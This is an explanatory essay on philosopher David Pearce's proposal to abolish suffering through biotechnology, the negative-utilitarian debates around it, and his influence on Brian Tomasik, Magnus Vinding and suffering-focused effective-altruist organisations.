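# David Pearce's influence on effective altruism and suffering-focused ethics

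## What does David Pearce propose, and what ethics lies behind it?

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. He made the case in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he self-published online in 1995. He wrote it in about six weeks, he recalls in an interview, Sosis and Pearce's *David Pearce on What Is It Like To Be A Philosopher* (2022). Nick Bostrom, a young postgraduate who later helped to found the study of existential risk, emailed him many objections to it. The two went on to start the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+), in 1998 according to the EA Forum, an online forum for effective altruists. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and Pearce thinks the most important of these is our capacity to suffer.

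Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to help others the most. Some people in and around it, including the writers Brian Tomasik and Magnus Vinding, read Pearce and came to put reducing suffering first. Views that give this aim foremost priority are called suffering-focused ethics. These views vary widely. In their 2024 introduction to them, Knutsson and Vinding include strands of Buddhism and theories with individual rights, as well as the stricter view that Pearce holds. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who think that our effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one. A longtermist with suffering-focused values tends to worry about s-risks, which the EA Forum's *S-risk* entry defines as risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

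### Gradients of bliss

Pearce calls his programme the abolitionist project. Its goal is a world in which no creature has to undergo an experience below hedonic zero, the point where feeling is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The obvious difficulty with eliminating pain is that it makes us let go of hot pans and leave bad situations. As a teenager, Pearce was drawn to the idea of constantly stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, but he came to think that any workable scheme had to preserve the mind's sensitivity to information. Someone stuck at maximum pleasure would feel the same even if their house were on fire.

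Pearce proposes keeping the ups and downs of experience but moving the whole range upward. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a recorded conversation with Tomasik, he illustrated this with crude numbers. Life today runs from −10 to +10, while life in a later civilisation might run from +70 to +100. Someone in that civilisation who touched a hot pan might fall from +90 to +75. The fall would be steep, start on contact and end when the hand came away, so it would give the same warning as a burn does now, but the person would stay far above zero. Pearce describes such minds as animated by "gradients of bliss".

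Critics most often tell Pearce that pleasure needs pain for contrast. He answers by pointing to people with chronic pain or lifelong depression, who can spend years almost wholly below hedonic zero with no matching joy. A life wholly above zero is not obviously stranger. He also points to people who are unusually happy, such as Jo Cameron, whom he describes as extremely "hyperthymic" in an anniversary interview, Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (2025). The term means that she has an unusually high hedonic set-point, the level of mood to which a person tends to return after good and bad events. He wants scientists to study people like her systematically, partly to find the hidden drawbacks of being happy by nature.

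If Pearce describes her correctly, a person can live with a high baseline, but his proposal needs more than that. Nobody has lived at +70, and it is an open empirical question whether a dip from one kind of bliss to another would make someone pull their hand off a hot pan as fast as agony does.

### Means and timetable

For humans, Pearce relies mainly on germline editing, which changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm so that descendants inherit the change. In *The Pinprick Argument*, published by BLTC Research in 2005, he reasons that most parents would rather not have an anxious or depressed child, and that they need no grand theory to act on that preference. Once parents can choose, he expects their choices to raise the set-point of the species with each generation, as genes that made our ancestors miserable but helped them reproduce lose their advantage.

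Wild animals make no such choices, so for them Pearce proposes gene drives. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, which lets a trait spread through a wild population even when it lowers fitness. Pearce would use gene drives to regulate fertility and end predation. He says he wants to turn predators into herbivores, though critics sometimes accuse him of wanting to exterminate them. No such technology was in prospect in 1995, so the original manifesto relied on self-replicating nanorobots to reach the oceans. For farmed animals, he counts on cultured meat, which producers grow from cells, becoming cheaper than meat from slaughtered animals. He expects legal bans to follow once people can give up farmed meat without sacrifice. He leaves computers out of the project because he thinks they cannot feel.

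Pearce's genetic proposal looks harder to carry out than it did thirty years ago. According to *The Hedonistic Imperative (2026)*, a successor manifesto on his website, HedWeb, heredity accounts for roughly 40–50% of the variation in how happy people say they are, but it works through thousands of gene variants with tiny effects. Gene editing would therefore have to change many variants at once, and some of them presumably have other functions in the body.

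Pearce's forecasts have grown more cautious. In 2005 he expected parents to be choosing their children's genetic makeup routinely "within the next few decades", and saw a fair chance of worldwide veganism by the second half of the century. In 2022 he told Sosis that if people came to see a disposition to misery as a genetic disorder, like cystic fibrosis, medicine could phase it out in 100 to 150 years, but added that people don't see it that way. By May 2025, in Pearce and Joy, he feared that suffering had "at least several centuries" left. William Joy had asked whether superintelligent AI might shorten the wait. Pearce said no, and his reasons were mostly about people, so faster science would help with few of them. Every prospective parent in the world would have to accept editing, and the reproductive revolution had stalled after the scandal over He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited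 the genes of human babies. Cultured meat was slow to reach the shops while factory farming spread. Humanity would also have to consent to re-engineering nature, and even the pilot studies for that, small artificial ecosystems without predators, were still wholly theoretical.

### Negative and classical utilitarianism

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, which means he thinks the right aim is to minimise suffering. This view is usually contrasted with classical utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of happiness minus suffering, so that enough happiness can make up for any amount of pain. In 2025, Pearce accepted the label "lexical negative utilitarian", which describes someone who picks the outcome with the least suffering and considers happiness only to break ties.

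Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" shows how the two views differ. The happiness of the city of Omelas depends on the torment of one child. If the city is large and joyful enough, happiness minus suffering is hugely positive, and the classical utilitarian has to count Omelas as better than no city. Pearce says he would walk away however favourable the trade-off.

Most readers find that answer appealing, but it may not be evidence for negative utilitarianism. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the founders of effective altruism, discusses utopias built on forced suffering in his 2013 essay *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He thinks they repel us because the citizens' joy depends on *using* the child. Building such a utopia still seems wrong even if it contains less suffering overall than the alternative society, yet a negative utilitarian would have to approve.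 So the story supports rules against using people at least as well as it supports counting only suffering.

Pearce raises a case of his own against classical utilitarians. "Utilitronium" is matter and energy arranged to produce as much pure bliss as physics allows, and a utilitronium shockwave would convert everything within reach into it. In the civilisation that lives between +70 and +100, nobody suffers and everybody is happier than any human has ever been, yet *H* is still far below what the same atoms could yield. A classical utilitarian with the power to launch the shockwave therefore ought to do so, even though it would destroy that civilisation. In 2018 Pearce suggested a compromise, which was to spare our own small region and convert the lifeless rest of the accessible cosmos. This would come very close to the maximum but still fall short of what classical utilitarianism strictly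 requires.

Pearce considers it an advantage of negative utilitarianism that it creates no duty to wipe out a blissful civilisation. He is right if happiness has no moral weight, but not on the lexical version, where happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. The civilisation and the utilitronium that would replace it both contain no suffering, so if the conversion is painless, the shockwave is better on this version because it produces more happiness.

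Pearce's accounts of his position vary. In a July 2024 email reported by Knutsson and Vinding, he described a "strong" view on which happiness exists but morality is only about suffering, with no obligation to create new happiness. That version avoids the shockwave but runs into another of Ord's cases, in which a painless utopia loses nearly all its joy. Its people are left with muzak and potatoes but still do not suffer, so a strong negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss. It is hard to see how Pearce can, on principle, both avoid the shockwave and object to this outcome.

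This makes his promise of superhuman bliss odd. He explains that boredom, disappointment and even the faintest regret that life could be better are all negative experiences, so a thorough pain-minimiser has to get rid of them too. That is a reason to remove those feelings, but a mind that is mildly content and wants nothing more would also be free of them. His strategic reason seems stronger. In the 2005 essay he observes that negative utilitarians are few and likely to stay so, and that they may do best by promoting happiness, which nearly everyone wants, without mentioning their theory.

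Pearce follows this advice much of the time. He repeatedly says that the abolitionist project needs no negative utilitarian premise, and worries that talk of his ethics harms it. Nobody has to be a utilitarian to favour anaesthesia in surgery, and the World Health Organization already defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. Raising hedonic set-points also leaves people's values alone. Supporters of a hundred different football teams can all become happier even though their teams cannot all win. Tomasik, in the same 2018 conversation, thought that raising set-points would ease some conflicts but leave others, because some agents, such as power-seekers and classical utilitarians who need resources, want as much as they can get.

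Pearce is surely right that people with many different beliefs can support reducing suffering, other things being equal. But he proposes genetically rewriting every wild species until nothing feels pain, and whether that deserves centuries of effort depends on how much reducing suffering matters compared with everything else people value. By Pearce's account, even Bostrom, who was interested in gradients of bliss as a way to build a mind, thought the plan for wild animals "pretty crazy".

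### The world-destruction objection

The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism is theoretical. A world without sentient life contains no suffering, so if the only aim is to minimise suffering, no world can be better, and it would be right to end all life painlessly if someone could. Almost everyone thinks this would be monstrous, so critics conclude that the theory must be false. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces the objection to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it in 1955 against his own view, and to R. N. Smart, who published it in English in 1958.

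Pearce thinks that non-existence would have been better than the history of life so far, and told Sosis that he would, "fancifully", press a notional OFF button. But he denies that this view implies anything about how people should act. He said in 2018 that the world has no such button, and that people who care about suffering get further by working with religious and secular lovers of life to phase out the biology of suffering. Tomasik agreed that negative utilitarians should not aim at destruction. He argued that they would almost certainly fail and that the attempt would turn others against the cause of reducing suffering, much as he thinks violent activists have damaged the animal rights movement.

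These replies are convincing as guidance for actual people, but they don't answer the objection, because they depend on facts about our situation that the objection assumes away. Pearce conceded in *The Pinprick Argument* that a negative utilitarian would be logically compelled to accept the end of the world if it could come painlessly. The essay then considers a case he finds more troubling, in which the only pain left in the world is one pinprick. Treating that pinprick as reason enough to wish the world away makes the theory look frivolous, but denying that it is enough requires a cut-off between pains that matter and pains that don't. Pearce admitted that it was unclear how the theory could then recover its coherence.

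Ord's essay challenges this cut-off. The challenge is especially relevant here because he reads Pearce as holding that happiness can outweigh small pains but not horrors like Auschwitz. Ord considers a series of pains from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the last. If no single step makes an infinite difference, then agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick. And if some happiness can outweigh a pinprick, enough happiness can outweigh agony. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to accept a sudden jump in badness somewhere in the series. Ord's main, simpler argument is that people willingly accept some discomfort for a greater good, as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre, and a theory that condemns such trades is bad for the people it is meant to protect. His essay has drawn long rebuttals. Knutsson (2016) complains that it makes strong claims without directing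 readers to the published work that disputes them. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, Vinding (2022) accuses Ord of misrepresenting both negative utilitarianism and Karl Popper, whose remarks inspired it.

In his 2019 paper, Knutsson instead argues that classical utilitarians are in no better position. If someone could painlessly replace everyone alive with beings who were slightly happier in total, a classical utilitarian would have to call that right as well. In one of his examples, for which he cites Pearce, a paradise without suffering is replaced by a marginally better one, which is the same idea as the shockwave. Knutsson finds the classical version more objectionable, because we sometimes accept killing to prevent something worse, as in putting down an injured animal, but hardly ever to add pleasure. This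 is a good answer to classical utilitarians who use the objection to recommend their own theory, but it doesn't answer someone who rejects both theories because both permit the killing.

Knutsson and Vinding add that the objection applies to only one suffering-focused view. A person can put suffering first and also hold that killing violates rights, or that death is itself a harm. Refuting negative utilitarianism also would not show that happiness can make up for torture. Pearce cannot appeal to rights or the harm of death, because his only standard is minimising suffering. If the abolitionist project succeeded, the conflict would end, since a world without suffering would be at least as good by that standard as an empty one. By his own estimate that is several centuries away, and until then an empty world would still be better by his standard.

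## What evidence is there that Pearce shaped these communities?

The best evidence concerns Brian Tomasik, who has described several times how he came to put suffering first. In June 2006, when he was 19 and had thought of himself as a utilitarian for about a year, he read *The Hedonistic Imperative* and wrote to Pearce with questions. In *History of This Website*, on his site Essays on Reducing Suffering, he recalls that until then he had been "a very ordinary utilitarian" along the lines of the philosopher Peter Singer. He thought happiness was pretty important and creating new happy beings was a moral priority. During 2006 he came to think that happiness couldn't compare with the awfulness of something like torture. He credits this change to Pearce's writing and to a friend who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering.

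His later accounts are consistent with this. In *Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative*, Tomasik (2016) called the book "very influential on my life" and one of the key factors behind his focus on suffering. Two years later, in his conversation with Pearce for the Future of Life Institute, he said the book had moved him toward this focus "along with other factors".

Asked in *Interview with Brian Tomasik* (Wiblin, 2012) what first led him to care about doing good, Tomasik named Singer and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whom he had heard speak in late 2000. He mentioned Pearce only as the host of his website. He also said that reducing suffering had been his main priority for about twelve years, which dates that priority to around the time of Nader's speech. The accounts fit together if Pearce's influence was fairly specific, in that Tomasik already wanted to reduce suffering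 and Pearce helped persuade him that preventing it matters much more than creating happiness.

Tomasik was already thinking about wild-animal suffering when he read Pearce. His *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering* begins in May 2005, when Singer's essays convinced him that animals could suffer. In July he read a book by the philosopher Bernard Rollin which mentioned that insects might be sentient, and the spider webs in his basement took on "a new, horrible significance". That October he wrote to Singer to ask whether a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest if insects can feel and most of them die painfully within weeks. He also came across the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's argument that suffering predominates in nature because most species have far more offspring than can survive. He read Pearce's manifesto the following June and describes it as perhaps "one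 of the last straws".

The letter to Singer is better evidence than any of the recollections because it was written at the time, and it shows that Tomasik had the central worry eight months before he read Pearce. The journal version of his best-known essay on the subject, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015), discusses Ng and Singer but not Pearce.

No one can know what Tomasik would have believed if he had never found the book. He thinks the painful inflammation of the oesophagus he had as a teenager plausibly contributed to his unusually strong reaction to extreme pain. Given that history, and because he had already read Singer, Rollin and Ng, he might well have reached a similar view without Pearce.

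Pearce's practical help is easier to assess. He answered Tomasik's letter by asking "how can I encourage you to get a website?" Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute* dates the domain utilitarian-essays.com to 12 June 2006, so Pearce must have acted within days. Tomasik had previously only sent his essays to friends. He learned HTML to put them online, and Pearce and a colleague, James Evans, hosted them for free. By late 2012 the site had received about 120,000 unique visits, and Tomasik told Wiblin that nothing else he had done had achieved so much for its cost. Tomasik might have started a website eventually, but he started one that summer because of Pearce.

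### From the essays to the Center on Long-Term Risk

Tomasik found collaborators through the essays. Oscar Horta, a Spanish philosopher, wrote to him in 2008 about an essay on vegetarianism. They went on to discuss wild animals, and Horta raised the subject with friends in Spain and Latin America. In 2010 Tomasik started a Facebook group on wild-animal suffering. After a friend revived the group in March 2012, Tomasik met Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor there, and they became close collaborators. According to the encyclopaedia article *Brian Tomasik*, Singer had thought wild-animal suffering too speculative for earlier editions of *Animal Liberation*, and he credits Tomasik, Horta and the philosopher Catia Faria with influencing his decision to include it in *Animal Liberation Now*.

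On 11 July 2013 Tomasik opened a Facebook poll to name a new organisation that would research future suffering. He, Jonas Vollmer, Lucius Caviola and others founded it that month as the Foundational Research Institute. Tomasik left his job at Microsoft in October to concentrate on research. Gloor's *Our Mission*, an early page on the institute's purpose, gave its aim as finding the best ways to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. In 2016 Gloor and David Althaus published a paper at the institute on risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks), and in 2017 Max Daniel gave a talk on s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston. The institute took its present name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, in March 2020.

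Tomasik's testimony and the dated records support each step from Pearce's book to Tomasik's change of view, and from Tomasik's essays to the people he met and the institute he helped to found. The claim that Pearce shaped the institute as a whole is an inference, because Tomasik can speak only for himself. His co-founders could have come to care about future suffering through his essays, through Singer or in some other way.

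The institute has also moved far from Pearce's interests. Its research lead, Anthony DiGiovanni, works on "safe Pareto improvements", changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave no party worse off. Other staff look for ways to detect and reduce misalignment in large language models. Tomasik remains an adviser.

Pearce used to be an unpaid adviser to the Center on Long-Term Risk. An older version of its *Team* page, from 2023 or later, listed him among the advisers who reviewed and contributed to its work, but by November 2026 the center no longer listed him. The EA Forum's *David Pearce* entry, last edited in September 2022, still lists him as an adviser there and as a board member of the Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering and the Qualia Research Institute. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page dates his Qualia Research Institute position to 2021.

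Pearce's board seats are weak evidence of influence. An organisation may invite a well-known thinker onto its board because it already agrees with him, or because his name helps it. His former seat at the Center on Long-Term Risk does show that its staff regarded him as a colleague long after they had shifted their focus to AI.

*Four focus areas of effective altruism* (Muehlhauser, 2013), a post from July 2013, is more useful because Luke Muehlhauser was neither a follower of Pearce nor part of Tomasik's circle. At the time, he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. The post listed animal suffering as the last of the four areas and named Singer, Pearce and Tomasik as major inspirations for people working on it. So an informed outsider thought Pearce mattered to effective altruism while it was still forming. But Muehlhauser didn't say what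 anyone had taken from Pearce. The only organisation he knew of in the area, Effective Animal Activism, whose founders Tomasik had advised, recommended two charities that campaigned for vegetarian diets and against factory farming. People could support that work without having heard of Pearce's ideas about gene drives or gradients of bliss.

Tomasik goes further in the 2016 essay, writing that Pearce has had "an enormous impact in spreading suffering-reduction values", given how many people his message has reached. Tomasik is well placed to judge, but he also calls Pearce a friend and a visionary, and the number of people Pearce has reached doesn't show how many he persuaded.

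### Vinding and the Center for Reducing Suffering

Magnus Vinding is just as open about his debt to Pearce. In 2017 he edited a collection of Pearce's essays, and the next year he dedicated his book *Effective Altruism* to him (Vinding 2018). The dedication shows gratitude, but it doesn't show which of Vinding's beliefs changed or when. In one chapter, *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, which he also published separately, he says that he didn't start out with his present view. For a long time, he writes, his own mind "managed to repudiate" how terrible extreme suffering is. He attributes the change to arguments and real-world examples. He also quotes Pearce's warning that however vividly we think we can imagine agony, "the reality is inconceivably worse", and adds that even borderline intense suffering always surprises him by how bad it is.

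Vinding works at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which studies suffering-focused ethics and s-risks. The center says its team consisted of Vinding, Tobias Baumann and Alistair Webster until 2025, and that four more people then joined. Individual donors provide all of its money, and it hoped to raise $200,000 for 2026, according to its *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025). By comparison, the Center on Long-Term Risk had received over $1.2 million from a single funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry.

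The two centres share people, so they are not independent evidence of Pearce's influence. Tomasik advises both. Baumann wrote for the Foundational Research Institute in 2018 and is now a trustee of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Pearce reached this small group through at least two people, but its members have also been influencing one another for years.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's work partly departs from Pearce's. Its *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) includes a piece by Vinding on reasons not to prioritise the abolitionist project.

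### What they kept and what they changed

Vinding's ethics is close to Pearce's but not identical. He starts from classical utilitarianism but rejects its usual assumption that enough happiness can outweigh any suffering. He says that, as far as he knows, the view's founders, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, never argued for that assumption.

We normally let people judge for themselves whether a pleasure was worth the pain. Vinding thinks this works most of the time but fails in extreme cases. A person in agony may judge that nothing could make up for it, but we can also imagine a person in ecstasy judging that the pleasure could make up for any agony. These judgements conflict, and we cannot use the ordinary rule to settle which to accept. Vinding sides with the sufferer, and his principle of sympathy for intense suffering gives total priority to minimising "black" suffering, meaning moments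 of suffering that the sufferer would consider impossible to outweigh. He uses "red" for intense suffering that the sufferer thinks something could outweigh.

One of Vinding's examples is Dax Cowart, who was severely burned over two thirds of his skin in a gas explosion in 1973. Doctors treated him against his will for ten months, while he repeatedly asked to die. He later earned a law degree, married and lived what he considered a happy life. He still wished he had been allowed to die, and held that no happiness could compensate for what he went through. Vinding's principle is, in effect, that others should not tell Cowart he was wrong.

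Cowart is a persuasive example partly because he never changed his mind. But the principle applies even if the judgement lasts only "for a brief experience-moment", and people often take such judgements back. Someone at the worst point of an illness may be certain that nothing could be worth this, and a year later be glad to have lived through it. Under the principle, the earlier judgement overrides the later one. Vinding's reason is sympathy with whoever is worst off, but sympathy doesn't obviously require ignoring the later judgement.

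The principle helps with the pinprick, the case that troubled Pearce. Nobody thinks a pinprick is beyond all compensation, so it never counts as black suffering, and the sufferer's own judgement supplies the cut-off that Pearce's theory lacked. Toby Ord's objection to sudden jumps in badness still applies, because a black pain can be nearly identical to a red one and still count as worse than any amount of the red one. Vinding accepts that a split second of black suffering is worse than red suffering of any length, although he expects the choice to arise mainly in theory, since prolonged extreme suffering will almost certainly turn black.

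In practice this gives Vinding a narrower target than Pearce, who wants to remove every experience below hedonic zero.

Tomasik disagrees with Pearce most clearly about happiness. Pearce promises bliss far beyond anything people feel today, and Tomasik finds it hard to care about that. In an essay from 2022 or later on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik responds to an objection that he traces to the researcher Carl Shulman. The objection is that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because an animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from a single act of sex, but engineered minds need not have this imbalance. Shulman argues that Tomasik would weigh pleasure and pain more evenly if he had felt pleasures as intense as torture.

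Tomasik grants that such "superhappiness" is probably possible and that feeling it would probably change his mind, but he doesn't think this gives him a reason to change it now. He thinks happiness largely consists of wanting one's present state to continue, so an hour of overwhelming happiness would change his mind partly by changing what he wants. He compares it to a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder people, which Gandhi would refuse to take. A mind that felt an overwhelming urge to make paperclips might also keep some of that urge afterwards, but nobody thinks we should try that to find out whether paperclips matter. Tomasik would turn down a million years of superhappiness if it required one hour of equally extreme suffering.

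Pearce would presumably turn it down too, since on his view no amount of happiness justifies suffering, but he and Tomasik defend the refusal differently. Tomasik treats moral views as "biases that we choose to keep", so he can admit that his own rest on his emotional make-up. Pearce is a moral realist. He told the Future of Life Institute that pleasure and pain disclose "the world's inbuilt metric of value and disvalue", and that anyone who could feel another person's agony would understand why it is objectively bad. This makes Shulman's objection harder for him to dismiss. If we can learn how bad agony is by feeling it, we should be able to learn how good superhappiness is in the same way, and Pearce would need some reason to trust the first judgment more than the second.

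Tomasik is also less strict than Pearce about minor pains. He thinks an extra week of joyful honeymoon for two people would justify someone else's stubbed toe, and he gives near-absolute priority only to preventing horrors such as burning alive. He and Vinding both kept Pearce's conviction that agony matters more than anything else, but dropped the idea that even slightly unpleasant experiences have the same priority.

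### Who took up the biological programme

A few small groups adopted Pearce's plan to change the biology of suffering. Invincible Wellbeing, where he has served as director of bioethics, has promoted what it calls "compassionate breeding" of animals in agriculture and biomedical research, according to the EA Forum's *Invincible Wellbeing* entry, which relies on sources from 2021 and 2022. The group also hosted a podcast, *Hedonia*, in which scientists discussed related research. The Qualia Research Institute's work matches this plan less closely. It studies what makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant, which the plan would require knowing, but genetic engineering is not its main focus.

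The Far Out Initiative is the closest match. Joshua Michael Sparks founded it in 2023 "in conversation with" Pearce, according to Manifund's *An Update* (2026), a post on a website where donors fund projects. The initiative is a public benefit company, a business with a stated social purpose. Jo Cameron, the unusually happy woman whom Pearce wants scientists to study, inspired it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Profile* of the company, the blogger Scott Alexander introduced her as a "Bio-Arhat", after the Buddhist term for someone who has attained liberation from suffering.

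Researchers found two notable differences in Cameron's DNA. She has a less active variant of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, one of the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals. She also lacks about 8,000 letters of DNA in a neighbouring stretch they named *FAAH-OUT*, which gave the company its name. Her anandamide levels are high. Unlike many people born unable to feel pain, she has not injured herself badly, and she appears to have a full emotional life.

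In 2026 the company was still seeking money for basic research into the brain circuits behind suffering. Its appeal, Manifund's *Valence Engineering*, calls Cameron's case "the empirical refutation" of the idea that chronic suffering is the human condition. If the description of her is accurate, her case shows that one person can live well with very little suffering. It also gives the company a more hopeful starting point than the thousands of tiny genetic effects behind ordinary differences in happiness, because two genetic changes would be much easier to copy. But the researchers identified only a candidate explanation, and a single case cannot show whether the same two changes would protect anyone else, or what harm they might do to people whose other genes and circumstances differ from hers.

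## Why do most of the people he inspired work on other things?

Tomasik and Vinding both credit Pearce with helping to focus them on suffering, and both have explained why they don't work on the abolitionist project. Neither thinks its success would be bad. In *Priorities for reducing suffering*, Vinding agrees with Pearce that humanity should ideally use biotechnology to abolish suffering, provided that is the best way to minimise it. But he asks what the thousand or so people who care most about suffering should do with their limited time and money. He compares them to animal advocates who don't want pets to suffer but put farm animals first, because they think the same money prevents more suffering on farms.

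### Will biology last long enough?

Tomasik's main reason is that he expects machine intelligence to replace biological life. In 2016 he thought most of that life would more likely than not disappear within a few centuries. Pearce expects suffering to last at least several more centuries, so if both forecasts are right, his programme might not be finished until there is little biological life left to improve.

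If biology does survive, Tomasik still sees little point in starting now. Either civilisation will have collapsed and nobody will have the resources, or it will have advanced and re-engineering ecosystems will be far cheaper than today. But cheaper technology won't help much if nobody has worked on winning people's consent in the meantime, which Pearce expects to be the slow part.

Pearce doesn't accept that machines will replace us. He told the Future of Life Institute that he expects superintelligence to be "our biological descendants enhanced by AI", and that he doubts AI will improve itself in a runaway explosion. In a posted response to Tomasik's essay (HedWeb, *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, 2016), he treated their disagreement as one about whether digital computers can have experiences, which he denies. Tomasik had anticipated this. He thinks that even a sceptic should assign some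 probability to conscious machines, and that there may be so many of them in the far future that a small probability dominates the calculation.

Tomasik also has an argument that applies even if only animals can ever suffer. Machines might take control without feeling anything, and if humans stay in charge, competition may erode their values. Animals evolved to feel both pleasure and pain instead of gradients of bliss, which suggests that pain may confer some advantage. If it does, people who kept the capacity to suffer could outcompete those who gave it up, and suffering would return. Tomasik thinks only a "singleton", a single power strong enough to stop evolutionary arms races, could reliably prevent this. He would therefore rather influence AI, politics or people's values than develop technology for better moods.

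Pearce told Joy that a civilisation without suffering could use "multiple genetic safeguards" to ensure that pain never recurs. Safeguards might stop pain from returning by accident, but Tomasik worries about people who would gain by removing them. To answer him, Pearce would need evidence that blissful minds compete as well as ours, or a way to impose the safeguards on everyone. Imposing them takes power, which Tomasik says we should focus on.

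Tomasik also worries that the research could do harm. Faster progress in neuroscience might bring powerful machine intelligence sooner and make it easier to build digital beings that suffer, and progress in biotechnology might make catastrophes more likely. He admits the net effect is hard to judge, so his worry is more a reason for caution than a case against the project. Pearce shares some of the concern about biotechnology. He called gene drives "a devastatingly effective weapon" for bioterrorists and censored part of what he wrote about them, which he had never felt the need to do when writing about AI.

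### Where most of the suffering might be

Vinding shares Pearce's doubts about digital sentience, so his case doesn't depend on machines being sentient. His most important argument is that expected suffering is spread very unevenly across possible futures. A government that wants to raise as much tax as it can should concentrate on the rich, because they have most of the money. Someone who wants to prevent as much suffering as possible should likewise concentrate on the worst futures, even if they are unlikely. Futures in which the abolitionist project succeeds are almost by definition not among the worst.

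Suppose there is a 99% chance of a future with 100 units of suffering and a 1% chance of one with 100,000. Weighted by probability, the likely future adds 99 units to the expected total, and the terrible one adds 1,000. Halving the suffering in the likely future would reduce the expected total by about 50 units. Cutting the chance of the terrible future by a tenth, from 1% to 0.9%, would reduce it by about 100.

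The result depends heavily on how likely the terrible future is. If its chance were 0.01%, it would contribute only 10 units, and cutting that chance by a tenth would save one. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, accepts that sufficiently unlikely catastrophes don't deserve priority, but he doesn't think we can be confident that astronomical suffering is that unlikely. It would require only that our descendants colonise space on a large scale and care too little about suffering. This could happen in many separate ways, and factory farming is a precedent for the lack of concern. He also estimates that space could hold more than ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever will, which makes a ratio of a thousand to one modest.

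The example also assumes that the two improvements are equally hard to achieve. Nobody knows whether a given amount of work would cut the chance of the terrible future by a tenth, by a millionth or not at all. If it cut the chance by only a twentieth, it would save 50 units and do no better than halving the suffering in the likely future.

The comparison also depends on whether work on abolition would make the terrible future less likely. If the effort that halved suffering in the likely future also cut the chance of the terrible one by a twentieth, it would prevent about 100 units of suffering in all, and Vinding's alternative would no longer prevent more. Pearce's position depends on something like this being true. According to Vinding, he and Pearce have agreed in conversation that avoiding worst-case outcomes is plausibly the main priority. They disagree about whether promoting the abolitionist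 project is a good way to do that, and Vinding doubts that it is among the ten best.

Vinding considers how someone on Pearce's side might argue that the best way to avoid spreading suffering through space is to eradicate it on Earth. The same was plausibly true of smallpox, since nobody can export a disease that no longer exists.

Vinding replies that smallpox was a much simpler problem than suffering. The virus did nothing useful for its victims, so doctors could eradicate it without changing how human minds work, whereas suffering evolved because it is useful to animals. He adds that even a group worried about smallpox in space would have done better to work on something other than eradication, because governments were already funding it.

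This second reply may help Pearce's case. Governments pay for treatments for human pain and depression, but none is trying to abolish suffering in every animal. Much of his project is therefore neglected, whereas smallpox eradication was not. Vinding argues more convincingly in his book that suffering could always re-emerge after its abolition. A civilisation that knew how to design minds without suffering would presumably also know how to create ones that suffer.

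### Technique and willingness

Pearce and Vinding mostly agree that people's values, more than technical problems, are the main obstacle to abolition. Vinding concludes that extra effort should go into making humanity more willing to reduce suffering. This would help the abolitionist project and make the worst futures less likely.

Pearce thinks people won't have a serious ethical debate about the future of suffering until they appreciate what is technically feasible. He wrote in 2016 that it was best to ignore the cruelties of nature as long as they were inescapable. He predicts that most people will eventually call compassionate stewardship of nature obvious and say they always believed in it. If he is right, drawing up technical plans is a way to change people's values.

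Vinding's counterexample is factory farming. Ending it would be technically straightforward, and Pearce calls it the world's greatest source of severe and readily avoidable suffering, yet most people go on paying for it. Knowing that a problem can be solved is therefore not enough. But people would have to give something up to end factory farming today, and Pearce expects them to ban it only once cultured meat means they no longer have to. The example is thus compatible with Pearce's view that technology can change minds, but harder to reconcile with the idea that plans alone can, and abolitionists have so far offered mostly plans. Vinding suspects that showing people horrific examples of suffering and giving them reasoned arguments would work better, though he calls this an empirical question.

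Tomasik is more pessimistic about people's generosity, but he thinks they will pay to improve their own moods whether or not altruists get involved. Companies already have good reason to look for better treatments for depression, and he thinks they would have found large improvements if these were easy to find. He also expects wealthy parents to drive the development of designer babies out of self-interest. He is right that the demand exists, but it hasn't led anyone to fund everything Pearce wants, as the Far Out Initiative's search for money shows.

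The problem with work on animals is that hardly anyone will pay for it. In 2016 governments wouldn't outlaw factory farming or even require more humane slaughter, so Tomasik couldn't imagine them funding costly research to make wild animals happier, though he thought a few rich "philfaunapists", his word for philanthropists who give to other species, might help on a small scale.

If willingness is so important, making humans unable to suffer could backfire. Tomasik wonders whether people who have never been depressed are less sympathetic to others, though he says the opposite could also be true. Vinding cites a study in which adults who reported childhood trauma showed more empathy than other adults, and those with the most severe trauma showed the most. In another, physical pain made people more sympathetic in their moral judgements. Vinding thinks it would be very dangerous to remove the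 capacity to suffer from humans, because they are the only beings who can reduce suffering systematically. If people are going to edit genes, he would rather they started by increasing compassion.

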